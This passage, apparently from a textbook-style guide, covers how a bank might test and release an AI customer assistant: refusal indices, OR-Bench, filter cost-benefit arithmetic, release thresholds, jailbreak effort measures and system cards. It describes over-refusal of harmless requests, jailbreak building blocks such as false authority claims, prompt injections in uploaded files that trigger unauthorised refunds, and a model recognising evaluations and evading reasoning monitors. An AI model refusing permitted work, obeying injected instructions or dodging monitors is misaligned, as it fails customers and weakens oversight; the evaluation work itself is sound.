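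The weighting can change which model scores higher. Suppose the index is an ordinary weighted average, and a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a helpful model refuses 92% and answers 95%. If refusals count for 70% of the score, the cautious model gets 90.3 and the helpful one 92.9. If they count for 90%, the scores are 96.1 and 92.3. A model that refused everything would score 70 under the first weighting and 90 under the second, just behind the helpful model. Anyone using such an index to choose a model should look at the two rates separately.

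Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. It also left malicious tool calls for a later version. The index can help the bank compare suppliers' models on the most serious misuse, but it has little bearing on wrongful refunds.

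The index also tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those include, but tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. The open-weight setup is realistic for misuse, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off. A company that plans to add a classifier to an open model would see different results.

### How OR-Bench makes harmless look-alikes

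One of the five tests builds on *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which supplies a large number of harmless prompts that look harmful. People can write a few hundred convincing prompts of this kind by hand, but newer models soon learn to answer them. Cui, Chiang and colleagues automated the writing in three steps.

1. A language model with few safety restrictions writes 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
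2. The same model rewrites each one into five requests that should be safe to answer but may still trigger a refusal. Its instructions rule out easy tricks, such as setting the request in a film or adding the word "legal".
3. Three other models vote on whether each rewritten request is safe. If they reject one, a further model answers it, and the request can still qualify if the voters find the answer harmless.

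This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. A harder subset contains the roughly 1,000 that at least three leading models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts helps identify models that answer everything.

The voting models agreed with the reference labels 93% of the time, compared with 94% for a human expert. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that pass are harmful. That could be as many as 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, which is more than the hard set contains. Models should refuse harmful prompts, so choosing the most-refused prompts for the hard set could concentrate harmful ones there. A team that builds its own hard set this way should have people read it.

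Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). The same pattern could appear between versions of one model. The first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo tested refused 57% of the harmless prompts in the hard set. A later version refused only 13% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. These models are obsolete, but anyone who retests only the problem they set out to fix could still miss this kind of side effect.

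The trade-off varies by model. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%. A fix that works well on one model may therefore not be worth using on another, so the bank should measure both refusal rates again whenever it changes supplier.

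### Weighing prevented failures against lost answers

Rates on a test set aren't enough to decide whether a fix is worthwhile, because harmless requests are far more common in real use. Suppose an assistant receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It currently answers 7.5% of the harmful requests and refuses 2% of the harmless ones. A broad new filter would lower the first rate to 3% but raise the second to 5%.

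failures prevented = 1,000 × (0.075 − 0.03) = 45

good answers lost = 999,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 29,970

The filter blocks 666 good answers for each failure it prevents. Whether that is too many depends on how harmful the failure is. Blocking almost any number of good answers is acceptable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but 666 is far too many to prevent one rude poem.

The bank can reuse its earlier harm weights of 50 for a stolen refund and 100 for a bad reply to a distressed customer. It also needs a weight for a lost answer, say 0.1. The 29,970 lost answers then add up to 2,997 units of harm. This is more than the 2,250 units avoided by preventing 45 stolen refunds but less than the 4,500 avoided by preventing 45 bad replies to distressed customers, so the filter does more good than harm only in the second case.

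The bank could also apply the filter only to conversations in which a customer has uploaded a document or asked for money. Suppose this narrower version lets through 4% of harmful requests and refuses 2.1% of harmless ones. It would prevent 35 failures and lose 999 good answers.

| Option | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Net benefit, harm weight 50 | Net benefit, harm weight 100 | Net benefit, harm weight 1,000 |
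|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new filter | 75 | 19,980 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad filter | 30 | 49,950 | −747 | 1,503 | 42,003 |
| Narrow filter | 40 | 20,979 | 1,650 | 3,400 | 34,900 |

At a weight of 100, the broad filter is better than no filter but less than half as good as the narrow one. Moving from the narrow filter to the broad one prevents ten more failures and loses 28,971 more answers, or about 2,900 for each extra failure prevented. The move makes sense only if one failure is worth more than about 290 units. A team that compared the broad filter only with no filter would not calculate this figure.

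A public index can give the opposite result. If refusals count for 70% of an ordinary weighted average, the broad filter would raise the assistant's score by 2.25 points. On this traffic, that weighting treats one harmful answer as equal to about 2,300 lost good answers, which may be reasonable for weapons but is far too cautious for refunds.

The result also depends on the guess that one request in 1,000 is harmful. If one in 100 were harmful, the broad filter would block only 66 good answers for each failure it prevented, and it would be worth having even at a weight of 50.

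Confirming the narrow filter's rise in false refusals, from 2% to 2.1%, with separate samples would require hundreds of thousands of requests in each. An easier method is to run the same 100,000 stored messages through the old and new versions and look only at those where the decisions differ. The narrow filter should add about 100 refusals of harmless messages, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. The broad one would add about 3,000, and a sample of those would show which customers' messages it was refusing.

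## Deciding on release and testing afterwards

After the retests, someone at the bank has to decide whether to release the assistant to customers. Most of the tests will have gone well, a few tickets will still be open, and the launch date will be close. People who want to launch can usually interpret the results in a way that supports launching, so the bank should write down before the tests which results would stop the launch.

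### Thresholds, open findings and accepted risks

The bank's conditions, and what the final tests found, might look like this.

| Risk | Condition for release | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refund | The tool makes no such payment in any direct test | None in 5,000 requests | Release |
| Bad reply to a distressed customer | Failure rate below 2%, with 95% confidence | 15 failures in 1,000 conversations | Staff take these conversations |
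| Refusal of harmless requests | Below 3% | 2.1% | Release |

The assistant did not pass the test on conversations with distressed customers, which allowed at most 12 failures. It failed in 1.5% of them, but an assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would do that well about 15% of the time, so the result doesn't reliably show that the true rate is below 2%. The bank can still launch the assistant if it sends these conversations to trained staff, since a failed condition can restrict a release without stopping it.

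The number of tests matters as much as the threshold. With 300 conversations, the bank could allow only one failure, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass only 20% of the time. With 1,000 conversations, the same assistant would pass 79% of the time. A team that sets a strict threshold but runs too few tests will probably end up ignoring it.

Some findings will still be open at launch. For example, a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can make the bank's assistant give a customer false information, and the supplier may take months to fix that. The bank can accept the risk, but a named manager should sign for it and record the reason. The record should also include an expiry date, because accepted risks tend to become permanent without one, and an event that would reopen the decision, such as the first time a customer loses money by acting on a false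 answer.

The power to block a launch should belong to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. At the bank, that could be the head of risk. The red team supplies evidence but is badly placed to decide, because it knows little about what a delay would cost. If the chief executive overrules the head of risk, the written record should include the reason.

Developers of the most capable models also set capability thresholds that determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes some of the evidence that GPT-6 Astra reached this level. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown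 flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI could still release the model, but it had to strengthen its protections first. In August, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

Developers sometimes block a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Governments can also influence the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company first released that model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

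### Expert hours

Managers deciding on release need to know how much work it would take a determined attacker to get through. A success rate is a poor basis for the decision if such an attacker will succeed eventually. AISI measures the work by timing its own experts as they look for a universal jailbreak, and it counts a jailbreak only if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

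AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Using a public attack, an expert took 10 minutes to get the first system to comply with requests for help with biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

That is a roughly fortyfold increase, but it rests on one search of each system, and search times depend on luck. If a tester had the same small chance of success in every minute, the search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. The better evidence of progress is that the public attack broke one system, while breaking the other took a new attack. AISI eventually broke both systems, as it had every other system it had tested.

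Protection varies a great deal by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's team, describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer may have built a classifier for biology and nothing comparable for other harms. A model can therefore look very secure in its developer's documents while people online post its failures within a day.

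The provider matters too. For the latest models, Davies' team needed about 30 minutes with some companies' products and about five hours with others'. Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because anyone can cheaply train away their refusals and the developer can't patch downloaded copies.

As the public agent competition had suggested, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' resistance to the competition's attacks with their scores on a difficult science test and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to talk to the model in a cipher that a weaker monitoring model can't read. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. The bank should therefore ask its supplier what defences the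 model has against the specific harms the bank is worried about.

These timings predate AISI's automated attack of February 2026. A program that runs overnight needs hardly any expert time, so the hours recorded in 2025 may be a poor measure of what an attacker with such a program could do.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures jailbreaking effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a fictional manual. Another 21 support the attack, for example by falsely claiming authority, 17 disguise the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

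The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had assembled. They tested each on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The results are from mid-July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
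|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

One in 16 random combinations worked on Grok, compared with more than three-quarters of the expert ones. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses, but succeeded more often. Across the ten pairs of model and harm area for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A company with no jailbreak experts could therefore use a random search to find most of its models' weak areas.

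A newer version is not necessarily safer. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did the same or worse in the other four areas.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, since nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or some 300,000 of the 100 million, could still work. All 500 expert combinations also failed, which makes such a large number less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

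FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, including AISI's automated attack. This omission could matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

The group's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards builds on the same set of attacks. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend layered defences, such as independent filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Other developers already use all the necessary methods in their products.

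If a model fails the standard, its developer has left out protections that competitors use. Meeting the standard is therefore a sensible condition for buying a model, although it doesn't show that the model is secure. The bank could require its supplier to meet the standard and spend its own testing budget on how the model handles refunds and distressed customers, which the standard doesn't cover.

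### What hours and dollars leave out

Finding a jailbreak takes far more money and time than reusing it. If somebody spends $14,000 on a jailbreak and sells it to 1,000 people, each needs to pay only $14. The seven-hour attack on AISI's second system would likewise take minutes for anyone who had a copy. How quickly a developer notices and blocks a new jailbreak may matter as much as how hard it was to find.

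It is also hard to separate the tester's skill from the system's strength. Work that took one of AISI's specialists seven hours might take a competent programmer seven weeks, or an afternoon for someone who had just broken a similar product. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* notes that FAR.AI's prices cover API credits, the fees for using the models, but exclude the experts' wages and the work of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that the prices measure how hard an attack is to find with those tools, not what it would sell for on a market.

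Attacks also get cheaper over time. If the cost of running a search halved every year, a $14,000 jailbreak would cost $3,500 after two years even if the attacker learned nothing new. Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric", has found that attackers' methods improve whenever the defences do. An effort figure should therefore include a date and the exact version of the system. Other factors can raise the figure, such as the risk that the company bans the attacker's account or reports the attacker to the police.

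For fraud, the bank can compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would earn. Suppose a skilled tester needs three days to get past the new safeguards, which would be about £1,500 of work. The refund tool now pays each customer at most £100 a month without staff approval, so a fraudster would need 15 accounts to recover the cost in the first month. That will put off most people working alone, but not a gang with 200 accounts or anyone who finds the method on a forum, and the bank should plan for both. The comparison is of little use for an attacker who wants to cause harm and doesn't care about profit.

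### Reading OpenAI's system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards, usually published on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several kinds of attack, which provide evidence of varying strength.

In one test, OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreaks on Astra and earlier models without the classifiers that protect the released product. Attacker models, including the company's own GPT-Red, had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Astra refused most of them and its predecessors did much worse, which OpenAI says is to be expected. The comparison therefore overstates Astra's improvement, just as injections written for Gemini 2.0 made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was. The same problem may affect the figures in OpenAI's earlier announcement, which reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's cyber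 jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%.

Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra had not simply memorised that attacker's style. A second test was fairer to the older models, because its attackers could adapt to each model's answers over several turns. When attackers had n attempts, a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again did better than its predecessors, against attackers quite unlike the ones used in training.

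The results for prompt injection depend on who chose the attacks. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. Gray Swan, using 1,810 selected attacks from its public contests, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% applied independently to each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist, and the bank should give Gray Swan's figure more weight because fraudsters also pick the attacks that work and try them repeatedly.

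A card for one model may not apply to its cheaper relatives. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, covers the versions of GPT-6 that most ChatGPT users received in October 2026. It gives their resistance to indirect injections as 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If the tests were the same, injections work on Luna about 20 times as often as on Astra, and a company that read Astra's card and then rented Luna to save money would greatly underestimate the risk.

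Cards can also change after publication. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to explain that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Later in September, it corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in the test's configuration. Anyone who relies on a card should save a dated copy.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) alongside the model on 17 November. In a review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the models became less resistant to jailbreaks during development and that OpenAI responded by adjusting their refusals of high-risk requests. By Mowshowitz's account, this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI released the models with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. It deserves credit for reporting the setback, which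 readers would not have guessed from the released models.

SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another fix in much more detail and traces the finding almost day by day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
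| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

One benchmark asks an agent to evade companies' screening for dangerous DNA orders. With the biology classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same help might work for a dangerous sequence. The updated version refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused them all from the start, so ordinary users would have been protected even without the update. But a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

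This is a good example of what early access is for, but SecureBio found the problem and confirmed the fix with the same benchmark. The published result therefore leaves open whether the model would still help with a related task that OpenAI had not heard about. It might, since a week is not long to make a deep change.

There is good reason to withhold dangerous prompts, but without them outsiders can't rerun the tests or check the judge's verdicts. Readers also can't assume that a model behaves the same way outside a test. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Outside testers can check some of a developer's results, but the model may recognise their tests too.

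### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

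The Act does not specify how many attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to set criteria in advance for which risks they would accept, and to release a model only if it meets them. They also agree to use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, to report to the EU's AI Office, and to keep monitoring the model after release. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way. The code makes a careless release harder to defend, but each company still chooses its own criteria, so there is no common threshold like FAR.AI's.

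These duties fall on the company that supplies the bank's model. The bank can ask the supplier for a summary of its adversarial tests, but those tests won't cover the refund tool.

### What comes back after launch

After a launch, testers can see what people type instead of guessing. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult production conversations, including cases its existing models had handled badly. It introduced these tests because models had nearly reached the top score on the older ones. Scores on these difficult cases don't measure ordinary use, but they help testers plan around problems that people really have.

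Launching with strict safeguards and loosening them later is often safer than the reverse. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as with earlier models. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a less capable model while OpenAI worked to reduce false alarms. The bank could similarly launch to 5% of its customers, with staff approving every refund, and relax the approvals once it has a month of records.

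A bug bounty brings in attackers the bank would never have hired. The bank should pay for each distinct weakness, not for each successful prompt. It also needs to give participants test accounts, promise not to prosecute anyone who follows the rules, and set a deadline for its replies. People who find a jailbreak by accident need a way to report it too. FAR.AI sent the full transcripts of its successful attacks privately to the companies concerned, but an outsider who can't find anyone to contact may post a transcript online instead.

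Each confirmed report should get a finding record and a place in the regression suite, and it may also change the plan's assumptions. Suppose that, according to the refund tool's log, the assistant attempted 45 unauthorised refunds in the first month and the tool rejected them all. In the tests, about 12% of malicious documents led to such an attempt. Either customers uploaded nearly 390 malicious documents, almost twice the 200 in the plan, or the fraudsters write more effective ones than the testers did. Someone should read the 45 uploads to find out. If the fraudsters' documents are more effective, the testers should learn from them and repeat the pilot. If there are just more malicious documents than planned, the bank should raise the exposures in its ranking.

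Suppose the bank also hears from a customer who lost £900 after calling a fraudster's phone number that the assistant had copied from a forged letter. The manager named this event when accepting the risk of false information, so the acceptance no longer stands. The bank should, that same day, stop the assistant from giving out contact details found in uploads, and it should put forged letters near the top of the next test plan.
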